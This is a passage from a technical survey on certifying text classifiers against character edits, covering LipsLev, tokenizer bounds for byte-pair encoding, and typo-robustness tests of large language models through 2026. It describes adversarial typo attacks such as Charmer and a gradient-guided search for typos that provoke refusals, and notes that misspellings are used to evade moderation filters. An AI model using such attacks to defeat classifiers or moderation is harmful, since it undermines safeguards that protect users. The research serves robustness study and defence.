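At distance 2, LipsLev was the only one of the three methods to certify any texts. On Fake-News with p = 1, robust accuracy must lie between 75.33% and 79.33%, a narrow range, though it was calculated from only 50 articles. The range is much wider on the other datasets, and LipsLev certified fewer than 2% of texts on SST-2.

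### Running times

The times below are averages in seconds, and the ranges cover the three norms at distance 1.

| Dataset | Exhaustive | Intervals | LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 15–29 | 17–32 | 0.0014–0.0097 |
| SST-2 | 2.3–4.2 | 2.9–5.2 | 0.0008–0.0047 |
| IMDB | 130–262 | 135–309 | 0.0019–0.0047 |
| Fake-News | 972–1,224 | 990–1,466 | 0.0089–0.017 |

The paper describes LipsLev as four to seven orders of magnitude faster than the other two methods, but the times it reports give smaller speedups, from about 900-fold (SST-2) to 165,000-fold (Fake-News).

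Interval bounds took longer than exhaustive checking in every case. To cover insertions and deletions, the method has to run every edited text through the network as far as the pooling stage before building its bounds, which is nearly as much work as an exhaustive check but doesn't give the exact answer. Exhaustive checking is therefore the better alternative to LipsLev at distance 1. It certifies more texts than LipsLev, and taking half a minute for a news article may be acceptable when auditing a model. LipsLev is more useful when a system must certify each message as it arrives, or when allowing two or more edits makes exhaustive checking impractical.

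### Longer texts are easier to certify

The texts that LipsLev certified at distance 1 were longer on average than those it failed to certify. The averages were 258.9 and 228.0 characters on AG-News, and 126.8 and 98.3 on SST-2. The exhaustive checks described earlier showed the same pattern.

Sum pooling may contribute to LipsLev's larger certified radii on longer texts. Every window adds to the class scores, so the margin can grow with length while G stays the same. In the toy network, a text with six "a"s and one "b" has a margin of 5 and a certified radius of 1. A text twice as long with the same proportions has a margin of 10 and a radius of 2.

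Length may also explain why certified accuracy on SST-2 was higher in the main experiments (14.6% to 18.7%) than on the held-out training texts (7.2% to 10.7%). The SST-2 training data contain many short phrases, while the test texts are whole sentences.

### What one convolutional layer shows

LipsLev shows that a deterministic proof can cover insertions, deletions and substitutions together without listing the edited texts. But its networks are poor classifiers by current standards. The best one for AG-News had 74.80% clean accuracy, while ordinary character-level networks in the earlier experiments reached 87% to 92%.

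Random deletion gives stronger results on the same dataset if a small chance of error is acceptable. At a deletion rate of 80%, CERT-ED had a median certified radius of two word edits, enough to cover any single typo. It therefore certified at least half of the articles against one typo. Even if these included all the articles it misclassified (6.7% of the total), its certified accuracy would be at least 43%, compared with 38.80% for LipsLev. But CERT-ED needs far more computation for each certificate.

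The theory behind LipsLev also allows several convolutional layers, each multiplying G by a factor. Looseness in these factors multiplies too, so certificates for deeper networks could shrink quickly. The proof does not cover subword tokenizers or attention, which need new mathematics.

No direct extension of LipsLev to larger models seems to have appeared by October 2026. Two surveys, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), describe the original method in their sections on language models. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) comes closer to current architectures with a transformer whose sensitivity is provably limited. It treats the surrounding text as a distribution of vectors and measures changes by the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution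 into another. Certifying such a model against typos would also require a bound on how far a single edit can move that distribution.

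## Character edits and subword tokenizers, 2018–2026

Interval bounds and LipsLev bound how much a network's output can change when its input symbols change. BERT and nearly all current language models take subword tokens as input, so extending these guarantees to them requires a bound on how many tokens one typo can change.

### One typo in byte-pair encoding

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is a common method for building a subword tokenizer. Training starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a collection of text. Each joined pair becomes a merge rule, and earlier rules have priority over later ones. The tokenizer splits new text into single characters, then repeatedly applies the highest-priority rule that matches, working from left to right, until no rule matches. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has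 50,000 merge rules and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The table applies a list of eight rules to "beautiful" and to the same word without its "i".

| Rule | "beautiful" | "beautful" |
|---|---|---|
| start | b e a u t i f u l | b e a u t f u l |
| 1. b + e | be a u t i f u l | be a u t f u l |
| 2. t + i | be a u ti f u l | no match |
| 3. f + u | be a u ti fu l | be a u t fu l |
| 4. a + u | be au ti fu l | be au t fu l |
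| 5. fu + l | be au ti ful | be au t ful |
| 6. be + au | beau ti ful | beau t ful |
| 7. ti + ful | beau tiful | no match |
| 8. beau + tiful | beautiful | no match |

The correct spelling, "beautiful", is one token and the misspelling is three, so deleting a single letter causes three token edits (one substitution and two insertions). Swapping two letters to get "beuatiful" causes four, because the tokens become "be", "u", "a" and "tiful". The model looks up a separate vector for each token, and the vector for "beautiful" need not resemble those for its fragments.

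*Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) mentions robustness to misspellings as a benefit of subwords, because the fragments of an unfamiliar word can keep its informative root. For example, "beautful" still contains "beau" and "ful". But attacks on subword models show that such fragments are often not enough to make a model robust.

### Charmer against BERT, RoBERTa and larger models

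In the paper that introduced Charmer, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared it with earlier attacks on models that classify AG-News articles by topic. The table gives each attack's success rate in percent and the average Levenshtein distance between the original and the altered text. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace whole words, and the other three attacks change characters.

| Attack | BERT, success | BERT, distance | RoBERTa, success | RoBERTa, distance |
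|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 29.90 | 20.66 | 27.55 | 16.96 |
| TextFooler | 78.98 | 53.18 | 84.48 | 52.45 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.51 | 11.75 | 56.81 | 11.81 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.02 | 6.25 | 88.91 | 6.55 |
| Charmer | 98.51 | 3.68 | 96.88 | 3.73 |

In a 240-character article, 3.68 edits are about 1.5% of the text. DeepWordBug made three times as many edits and succeeded much less often, so its results greatly overstated how robust these models are.

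The team reports that Charmer had success rates above 95% on every benchmark they tried, and also against Llama 2 and Vicuna, two large language models they used as classifiers. When attacking these two models, Charmer changed only the text to be classified, not the surrounding instructions.

Some of the successful edits may have changed a text's correct label. On an automatic measure of similarity with a maximum of 1, Charmer's texts for BERT averaged 0.95, compared with 0.84 for TextFooler's. A text could still score high if an edit changed "not" to "now".

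### Random merges during training

One remedy is to train the model on many ways of splitting the same word. BPE-dropout, which Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita proposed in 2019, skips each merge with a small probability during training. "Beautiful" then sometimes reaches the model as "beau", "ti" and "ful", broken into pieces much as a misspelled version would be. In translation experiments, this improved results on ordinary text, and more so on text with artificial misspellings. *StochasTok* (2025) applies a similar idea to large language models by randomly splitting tokens into smaller ones, mainly to help with tasks such as counting letters.

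Robust training does not always protect against typos. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that training against attacks that replace whole tokens raised Charmer's success rate by 3.32 percentage points compared with ordinary training. None of these methods proves that a model is robust, because the model may still perform badly on token splits that did not occur in training.

### From a token radius to a character radius

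Suppose a method proves that a prediction stays the same for up to R token edits, counting insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens. If one character edit never causes more than c token edits, k character edits cause at most kc. The certificate therefore covers at least

⌊R/c⌋

character edits. Finding a usable c is easy if the tokenizer first splits the text at spaces and then applies its merge rules to each word separately, because a typo inside a word leaves the tokens of all other words unchanged.

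Let L be the number of letters in the longest word of the original text, and suppose for now that all edits fall inside words and that every character takes one byte:

1. A word of n letters that receives j edits has at most n + j letters afterwards.
2. Each token contains at least one letter, so the old and the new word have at most n + j tokens each. At most n + j token edits turn one list into the other.
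3. Since n + j is never more than j(n + 1), each of the j edits accounts for at most n + 1 token edits.

Adding this up over all the altered words gives c = L + 1. For a text whose longest word is "beautiful", c is 10.

With real merge lists, an edit usually does less damage than this. Under the eight rules above, the worst single edit to "beautiful" inserts an unrelated letter, such as "x", between the "f" and the second "u", giving six tokens ("beau", "ti", "f", "x", "u" and "l"). A program can find this smaller value by tokenizing every one-edit version of each word, without running the model. To cover two or more edits, c must also hold for words that already contain typos.

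Deleting a space merges two words, and inserting one splits a word. Suppose the tokenizer cuts the text just before each space, so each piece is a word with the space before it. One edit then affects at most two pieces. If the longest piece has B bytes, k edits affect pieces totaling at most 2·k·B bytes, plus any bytes the attacker adds.

**Multi-byte characters.** GPT-2 and many later models build their tokens from bytes, and a character takes one to four bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding of Unicode. The letter "é" takes two, most Chinese characters take three, and an emoji takes at least three. An edit can therefore add up to four bytes. Since every token has at least one byte, c = 2B + 4 covers all character edits, including edits to spaces. If the edits stay inside words, c = B + 4 is enough.

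GPT-2's tokenizer also separates letters from digits and other symbols. Deleting the "1" from "a1b" therefore turns three pieces into one, so c has to be larger.

The conversion greatly reduces the certified radius. On AG-News, CERT-ED's largest median radius was 3 words. With c = 10, a radius of 3 tokens would cover no typos, and a radius of 25 tokens would cover only two. Certificates that count words avoid this loss for typos inside words. Certificates for token substitutions alone cannot be converted in this way, because the typo in "beautful" also changes the number of tokens.

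### Text that the tokenizer does not split

Splitting at spaces helps little when the text has few of them. Berglund and van der Merwe point out that Thai, Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, and that programmers often remove unnecessary spaces from code to make files smaller. The longest piece may then be the whole text, which makes the bound above useless.

Text added after a string and text added before it have different effects. For merge lists of the kind that training produces, Berglund and van der Merwe proved that appending text changes at most the last m tokens of the original, where m is the number of merge rules. They also found a list for which adding text at the front has no such limit. Its three rules, in order of priority, are

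1. c + ab
2. ab + c
3. a + b

In the string "abcabcabc", only rule 3 matches at first, and it creates an "ab" at the beginning. No "c" comes before this "ab", so rule 2 joins it with the "c" after it. The same happens with each later "ab", giving "abc", "abc", "abc". If an attacker inserts a "c" at the front, rule 1 joins it with the first "ab". That leaves the next "c" to join the next "ab", and so on, giving "cab", "cab", "cab", "c". The one inserted letter changes every token, and it would do so however many times "abc" was repeated.

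Training cannot produce this list, because rules 1 and 2 use the token "ab" before rule 3 creates it. Nidhögg (2026), in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, a preprint by an independent researcher, examines lists in which every rule comes after all the rules that create its parts. In that case, one inserted, deleted or substituted character causes at most

(m + 1)(m + 2)/2

token edits, however long the text is. Tokenization with such a list amounts to one pass through the text for each rule, in order of priority. Before the first pass, the two texts differ at one place, by one character. Each pass can add at most one more place where they differ. It can raise the number of token edits by at most one more than the number of places before the pass. The limit is therefore 1 + 2 = 3 after one rule, 3 + 3 = 6 after two and 6 + 4 = 10 after three.

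An attacker can reach the bound when the tokenizer has only one rule. If that rule joins "a" and "b", inserting "c" turns "ab", which is one token, into "acb", which is three. For long lists of rules, Nidhögg constructed examples with about m²/10 token edits, so no bound that holds for all such lists can be more than about five times smaller. For GPT-2's 50,000 rules, the bound is 1.25 billion token edits, which is useless as a value for c. A bound calculated for GPT-2's own rules might be far smaller.

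The preprint also analyzes that merge list without GPT-2's initial splitting. Tokens that end at least 129 bytes before an edit never change. Changes after the edit can extend any distance, because 244 of the rules join two copies of the same token. The first of these joins "l" and "l". With this rule alone, "llllll" becomes three "ll" tokens, and adding an "l" at the front moves every token boundary in the run, however long it is. Yet the token list only gains one "l" at the end, so a certificate stated in token edit distance counts one change, while a comparison at fixed positions in the text would find a difference at every character.

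### Lipschitz bounds for finite-state transducers

The tokenizer has Lipschitz constant c, since the token distance is at most c times the character distance. Computer scientists had studied such constants for finite-state transducers before anyone needed them for language models. These are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, are always in one of a fixed number of internal states, and write output as they go. A transducer can carry out BPE with a trained merge list because later text can affect only a limited number of earlier tokens.

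*Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers* (Henzinger, Otop and Samanta, 2014) calls a transducer K-robust if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. One of the paper's examples is not K-robust for any K. It turns a string of "a"s into a string of the same length, but the first letter determines how it translates all the others, so replacing that letter changes the entire output.

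No algorithm can decide K-robustness for all transducers, or even for all deterministic ones. For synchronized transducers, whose output never gets more than a fixed number of symbols ahead of or behind the input, an algorithm can check K-robustness in polynomial time if suitable automata can compute the distances. BPE is generally not synchronized because it writes one token for several characters, so the number of tokens falls further behind the number of characters as the text gets longer.

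A related problem is to find the largest edit distance between the outputs of two transducers that receive the same input. If one transducer tokenizes a text and the other tokenizes it with an extra letter at the front, this distance is the most that the insertion can change the tokens. *Edit Distance of Finite-Valued Transducers* (2026) extends the known algorithms to transducers that can give several outputs for one input. Even with a single output per input, the best known upper bound on the memory required is doubly exponential. BPE is easier to analyse than transducers in general. Nidhögg gives a polynomial-time test of whether one edit can have an unlimited effect, though calculating the exact maximum can take exponential time.

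A bound on the tokenizer is useful only if it can be combined with the bound on the model. Ordinary Lipschitz constants multiply when one function takes the other's output as its input, provided both bounds measure that output with the same distance. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) studies bounds on properties of data, such as which bytes a file contains regardless of their order. It shows that these bounds do not always combine and gives extra conditions under which they do. For a subword model, the simplest choice is to measure both the tokenizer's output and the model's input in token edit distance.

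### Guarantees without a bound on the tokenizer

RobEn and Unicode canonicalizers need no value for c, because they remove the edits they were built for before the tokenizer runs.

Random character deletion, as in RS-Del, does not need one either, because the tokenizer and model together can serve as the base classifier. But the high deletion rates leave fragments that are poorly suited to a subword model. For example, "beautiful" might lose four letters and become "eatfl", which a tokenizer with the eight rules above splits into five single letters.

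CERT-ED and AdaptDel delete whole words, so the remaining words keep their usual tokens unless the text already contains a typo. For typos inside words, this is better than deleting tokens and converting the result.

### Models that read bytes

Some models, such as Google's ByT5 (2021), read the bytes of a text directly instead of using a fixed subword vocabulary. One character edit changes at most four bytes, or one if all the characters are ASCII, so c is 4 or 1 regardless of word length. The drawback is a much longer input sequence. Under several kinds of artificial noise, ByT5 lost less accuracy than mT5, a similar model with subword tokens.

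Two later designs shorten the sequence by grouping bytes inside the model. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Meta published in 2024, starts a new group where the next byte is hard for a small helper model to predict. It scored about seven points higher than a subword model trained on the same data when researchers added character noise to HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. H-Net (2025) learns where to place the boundaries during training, and its developers also report that it is more robust to altered characters than subword models.

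These results are averages over random noise, so they are weak evidence about the worst case. CANINE reads code points instead of subwords, but a few well-chosen combining marks still defeated it.

Grouping bytes brings back part of the tokenizer problem, because a typo can change how the text is divided. Typos are hard to predict, so one can cause the Byte Latent Transformer to start a new group and divide the following bytes differently. A proof for the whole model would have to account for these shifts. Random deletion avoids this because it can treat a byte-level model as a black box. A UTF-8 character takes up to four bytes, so a certified radius of r bytes covers ⌊r/4⌋ edits with arbitrary characters.

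### Obstacles for transformers

Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles to extending LipsLev to transformers.

The LipsLev paper calls for methods to compute a tokenizer's Lipschitz constant c, which is the most token edits that one character edit can cause. For text split at spaces, the bound based on word length already provides one. LipsLev's proof works for any finite alphabet, so the symbols could be tokens. A small convolutional network that read tokens would then have a certified radius of ⌊g/(cG)⌋ character edits, where g is the margin and G is the most by which one token edit can change it. With c = 10, this network would need a margin ten times as large as a network with the same G that reads characters to certify the same number of edits. LipsLev certified few texts for two character edits on most datasets, so few would probably have a large enough margin.

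**Accuracy without a tokenizer.** Transformers that read single characters have performed poorly on tasks such as classifying IMDB reviews in Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long inputs in which models are trained from scratch. ByT5 and the Byte Latent Transformer were pretrained on large collections of text and did much better on language tasks, so this obstacle now seems smaller than the other two.

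Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant for arbitrarily large input vectors. The attention weight between two tokens depends on a product of their vectors, so the larger the vectors are, the more a small change can shift the weights. A finite vocabulary limits the size of the initial vectors, which makes a finite bound possible for texts of limited length, but that bound may be too large to certify anything. For images, researchers have either changed the network so that it has a known constant or calculated a bound that holds only near a particular input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider neither approach easy to transfer to Levenshtein distance. Insertions and deletions also shift all later tokens to new positions, which ARC-Tran can handle only in a transformer with one layer.

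## Typos and large language models, 2023–2026

Large language models are trained on web text that includes misspellings, so they may cope with typos without a special defence. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by altering questions and counting how many the models still answer correctly. The measured accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because edits that weren't tested might cause more errors.

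### GPT-4 and scrambled words

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) reported one of the earliest and most favourable results in *Unnatural Error Correction*. They scrambled all the letters of each word, including the first and last, in news sentences and asked models to restore the original. "Jon Rahm won", for example, became "oJn amRh wno". The news dated from March to August 2023, so the models were unlikely to have memorized it.

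GPT-4's repairs typically cut the Levenshtein distance (the number of character edits) between the scrambled sentence and the original by more than 95%. The other models did almost as well when each word's first and last letters stayed in place, but much worse when all the letters moved.

The models also answered questions about scrambled passages. For a baseline, the team replaced the letters with random ones, which made the passage useless. With scrambled passages, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the accuracy it gained over this baseline from a readable passage.

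In a third test, the models answered multiple-choice maths problems after seeing a few unscrambled worked examples. The table shows their accuracy (%) by the share of words scrambled in the problem.

| Model | None | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.9 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.8 | 49.6 | 40.9 | 29.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 26.8 |

A fully scrambled sentence is much further from the original than current methods can certify. But scrambling keeps every letter of a word, unlike a deletion or substitution. Cao and colleagues also left numerals intact, which later tests suggest makes a large difference in maths problems.

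### Random and chosen typos

Cao and colleagues scrambled letters at random. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, searched for harmful typos instead. Their attack repeats four steps:

1. It uses the model's gradients to find the most influential words in a question.
2. It creates a batch of altered questions, each with one new typo in one of these words. The typo hits a neighbouring key, doubles a letter, drops a letter or adds a space.
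3. It measures how likely each altered question makes the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question."
4. It keeps the question that makes this reply most likely.

The table compares percent accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, under four random typos and four chosen ones. The chosen typos used on Vicuna-33B came from an attack on Mistral-7B.

| Model | No typos | Four random typos | Four chosen typos |
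|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 39.2 | 27.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 40.3 | 29.8 |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 37.4 | 26.4 |

Random typos barely changed the accuracy of two of the three models, but the same number of chosen typos lowered the accuracy of all three by at least ten points. With eight chosen typos, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell to 19.2%.

GPT-4 lost much less accuracy. With eight typos, its score fell from 88% to 81% on GSM8K and by four points on each of two other reasoning benchmarks. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, lost between 10 and 14 points. Gan and colleagues conclude that typos barely affect models that understand text about as well as people do.

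The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the team chose the typos to mislead Mistral-7B and then gave the same typos to GPT-4. A search against GPT-4 itself might have found more harmful ones. The team also used only 100 questions per benchmark. Even for the smaller models, they searched for typos that provoke a refusal, and searching for typos that cause wrong answers could do more damage.

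### Inference and maths in twelve languages

Most people make typos by hitting the wrong keys, and the likely mistakes depend on the keyboard. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates these mistakes in 12 languages. It picks longer words more often, replaces letters with neighbouring ones on the local keyboard, and swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. It doesn't change numbers, whether written as digits or words. In most languages, people judged its typos more natural than those of a program that ignores the keyboard.

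The team tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and put typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words. The effect depended on the task. When the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, typos in 10% of the words left the Qwen models' accuracy nearly unchanged, and the OLMo models lost less than ten points even at 70%. On MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, the Qwen models' accuracy fell from about 40% without typos to about 27% with typos in 70% of the words.

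A model can often judge two sentences correctly even when a word is lost, because other words point to the same answer, but misreading one word in a maths problem can cause an error in a step that all later steps depend on. The accuracy of three Qwen models also generally fell as the number of typos rose in 60 harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

The kind of typo also affected accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter Gemma model on MGSM, averaged over four languages.

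| Source of typos | 10% of words | 40% of words | 70% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits that ignore the keyboard | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Wikipedia's edit history | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| Simulated typing | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better than arbitrary edits because their training data contain similar typos. If so, tests with arbitrary edits overstate the harm from ordinary typos. At the highest error rate, real errors from Wikipedia were nearly as harmful as arbitrary edits, but the Wikipedia collection also includes some edits that replace a word with one that has a different meaning.

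The effect of typos also varied by language. With typos in 10% of the words, the Gemma models' average score over all tasks rose slightly in English, from 56.4 to 57.5, but fell by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali. Testing only in English may therefore overstate a model's robustness for many users who write in other languages.

### Changed advice and wrong advice

For open-ended questions, a typo can change an answer without making it wrong. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, studied this in medical advice. They altered patients' messages in nine ways, including typos, extra spaces and a more dramatic tone, without changing the medical facts. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model then replied to both the original and altered messages.

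Language models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore collected new replies to the unaltered messages and subtracted the changes that occurred without any edit. They reduced each reply to three yes-or-no recommendations. The table shows the effect of typos in percentage points above this baseline, averaged over the four models. "Less care" means the advice shifted towards less medical attention, and the last column counts only the shifts that contradicted clinicians' judgement.

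| Recommendation | Changed | Less care | Less care, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage the problem at home | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| See a clinician | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Use a clinical resource | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

All three figures for changed advice are statistically significant, but of the other six, only 1.9 and 1.8 are. Most of the additional changes were therefore not harmful reductions in care. Some may have corrected bad advice, and the team found that overall accuracy on these messages stayed about the same.

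Extra spaces changed the advice less often than typos did but led to more wrong reductions in care, by 3.1, 2.4 and 1.6 points for the three recommendations. A canonicalizer that shortens each run of spaces to one would prevent this effect wherever the extra spaces fall between words. A more dramatic tone, which no certificate for a few character edits would cover, had the largest effect on advice about managing at home, changing it in 12.9% more cases than the baseline.

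The same team also tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases from medical examinations and dermatology, each with one correct answer. Some of the tests used simulated conversations with patients. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5% to 7.5%, depending on the format. In both experiments, a language model extracted the recommendation or diagnosis from each reply, so some apparent changes may be extraction errors.

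### GPT-5.4 with and without extended reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice and correct a typo. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested whether this helps. They put one random typo in 10% of the words of each question, either replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent characters.

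The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy in percent with reasoning off ("standard") and set to high ("thinking"). In BoolQ, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage; in PIQA, it answers questions about everyday physical tasks; and in HellaSwag, it chooses the most plausible continuation of a text.

| Task | Standard, clean | Standard, keys | Standard, swaps | Thinking, clean | Thinking, keys | Thinking, swaps |
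|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 | 77 | 87 | 89 | 70 | 86 |
| PIQA | 95 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 83 | 90 |
| HellaSwag | 83 | 77 | 86 | 86 | 63 | 78 |
| GSM8K | 97 | 93 | 82 | 96 | 87 | 73 |
| Average | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

With keyboard typos, the model lost an average of 14.7 points when it used extended reasoning and 9.3 when it didn't. The older GPT-4o lost 8.0. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse, perhaps because it carries an early misreading through more steps.

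The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Each figure for a single task comes from only 100 questions, so a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points. Chance could account for some of the gap between the two modes. Oddly, GPT-5.4 lost 11 to 19 points on BoolQ with keyboard typos, while Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, lost about one. The results may not apply to the newer models OpenAI has since released.

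Open models with seven to nine billion parameters answered a larger sample of 1,000 questions per task. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K problems fell from 84.5% on clean text to 70.6% with keyboard typos and 56.9% with swaps. Its accuracy was 84.0% with added filler such as "um" or "you know", so longer questions alone did not cause the drop. The team attributes most of the loss to typos that break words into unusual tokens.

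### Typos that change the problem

Zhu and colleagues did not exempt numbers from the edits, so a swap can turn 16 eggs into 61 and change the correct answer. The benchmark then counts a correct solution to the altered problem as an error. A model cannot recover the original number if it appears only once.

Typos in numerals account for a good part of the wrong answers. Among GSM8K problems that the four smaller open models had solved without typos, swaps led to a wrong answer in 77% of cases when they hit a numeral and in 33% when they didn't, so ordinary misspellings hurt these models too. But the GSM8K figures combine cases where the model misread the question with cases where the typo changed it.

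Studies may also disagree partly because some exempt numbers from typos and others don't. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, keyboard typos in 30% of the words reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.5% to 19.1%. Zhao and colleagues altered 70% of the words but left numbers intact, and the accuracy of other Qwen models fell from about 40% to about 27%.

It also matters which word a typo falls in. Zhu and colleagues also tested maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Swaps in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while swaps in an irrelevant stretch of the same length lowered it by 2.5, a drop that could be due to chance. Typos placed at random in a test will often fall in words that don't matter, which is another reason average accuracy can be much higher than accuracy against an attacker.

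### Correcting the text first

Spelling correctors protected BERT fairly well in 2019, but Zhu and colleagues had less success when they used them to correct questions for Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary spell checking recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard typos on BoolQ and 13% on GSM8K, but it lowered accuracy further on questions with swaps. It sometimes replaced a swapped word with the wrong dictionary word, which hid the error from the model.

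Asking the model itself to repair the question recovered half of the loss on GSM8K with keyboard typos. On BoolQ, however, it cut accuracy from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that it needed to answer the question. When a 70-billion-parameter model made the repairs instead, it recovered all of the loss on BoolQ with keyboard typos but none in the other three tests.

Three differences between the tasks may explain the apparent conflict between these results and GPT-4's near-perfect repairs in 2023. GPT-4 was a stronger model than the ones that made the repairs here, the scrambling kept all the letters, and the numerals were intact. A corrector cannot detect that "16" has been changed to "61", since both are valid numbers.

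Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on clean GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%, and on problems with swaps from 40% to 70%. The gap between clean and altered problems therefore grew from 2 to 20 percentage points.

### Larger models usually lose less

Typos affected larger models less in most of these experiments, but not consistently. In the multilingual study, typos in 10% of the words lowered the average score of the smallest Gemma model by 9.9% and that of the largest by 3.7%. Among the Qwen models, the smallest and largest both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. Llama-3.3-70B lost 13 points on GSM8K with swaps but almost nothing with keyboard typos, while models a tenth of its size lost accuracy with both.

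*LANTERN* (2026) reports no clear link between model size and robustness on three harder reasoning benchmarks. On one of them, Phi-4 had the largest loss, at 9.79%, while two smaller models improved slightly. These results may be weak evidence of how well the small models read misspelled text. A model that mostly guesses has little accuracy to lose, so comparing losses favours weak models.

Better reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness either. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found that reasoning ability and robustness were only loosely related in models that use software tools. Reasoning models often failed to filter out noisy information and sometimes invented explanations for it. The benchmark covers noise in users' requests and in tool output, a much broader category than typos.

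### The case that scale has largely solved the problem

People who consider typos a minor threat can point to how quickly models' accuracy losses shrank. Eight typos halved Mistral-7B's accuracy on maths problems but lowered GPT-4's by seven percentage points. Even small open models now lose little accuracy from typos in one word out of ten when they sort texts into a few classes, as in most certification papers. Realistic typos do less harm than the arbitrary edits in many tests, and some of the remaining errors come from typos that no reader could correct.

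Certification often lowers accuracy more than the typos it guards against. RobEn lowered BERT's clean accuracy by an average of ten points. Over four other tasks, random typos in 10% of the words lowered GPT-4o's score by an average of eight points when they hit neighbouring keys and six when they swapped letters, though swaps lowered it by 18 points on GSM8K. LipsLev's best classifier for news articles misclassified about a quarter of them even without typos. Someone who wants a reliable classifier may do better with a stronger model than with a proof that a weak one is consistent. An attacker who can rewrite a message freely also has no reason to stay within two character edits, so the proof may rule out only the least important attacks.

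### The case that guarantees still matter

The opposing case starts from the difference between average and worst-case accuracy. Suppose a model misreads one in a thousand of the roughly 5,300 strings within one edit of a 100-character text. A test with one random edit per text would show about 99.9% accuracy, but each text would have about five misread versions on average, and an attacker needs only one. If every text had at least one, robust accuracy would be zero.

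This gap appears in practice. Four random typos lowered Vicuna-33B's GSM8K score by less than one point, while four chosen ones lowered it by almost 12. Charmer's success against Llama 2 and Vicuna is further evidence of it. The tests of GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 described above used random typos or typos chosen for another model, so they don't show how these models would perform against typos found by searching directly against them.

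Small classifiers also remain useful because running a large model on every message costs more and takes longer. They can filter spam, route requests to the right department or flag messages for closer review. Some people misspell words deliberately to get past moderation filters.

A system can try to limit the damage from typos by acting only when its classifier is confident. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) shows the weakness of this approach in models that turn short requests into decisions. A fine-tuned model called Laya was 1.2 points more accurate than a rival, Jev, on clean English requests and 2.3 points more accurate on Portuguese ones. With random noise, Laya was at best half a point ahead and at worst 2.7 points behind. A few typos, found by searching for harmful ones, were enough to flip decisions Laya had made with confidence. A high confidence score on the unaltered text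 therefore cannot replace a certified radius.

In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that people who go to court without a lawyer may make the most errors and also be the least able to notice a wrong answer. About three quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one such person. Legal benchmarks use questions that experts have written and tidied up, so Lou and Shin regard the scores as an upper bound on how well models serve these users. In a small experiment, three models performed worse on altered exam questions. Besides typos, Lou and Shin are concerned about missing facts and mistaken ideas about the law.

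Names, reference codes and doses are a harder case because a single edit can change the correct answer. "5 mg" and "50 mg" are one edit apart, and a certificate over the full edit ball would require the model to give the same answer to both, which would be dangerous. Relying on the model to guess what the user meant is also risky. A better safeguard is to choose codes so that any two valid ones are at least two edits apart. A single edit to a valid code then always produces an invalid one, and the system can ask the user to check it. The last digit of a bank card number provides this protection against substitutions, since changing any one digit makes the number invalid.

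Both cases are right, but they concern different quantities. The measurements support the claim that large models usually handle realistic typos well when classifying text. They give much less support to the claim that these models resist an attacker, and none to the claim that a model can recover a mistyped number. Certificates address deliberate attacks, but so far they mainly cover small models and tasks in which strings a few edits apart should have the same label.

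### Certificates for generated text

A certificate for a classifier guarantees that its label stays the same, but a language model that writes a reply has no single label. Its certificate must therefore specify what should stay the same.

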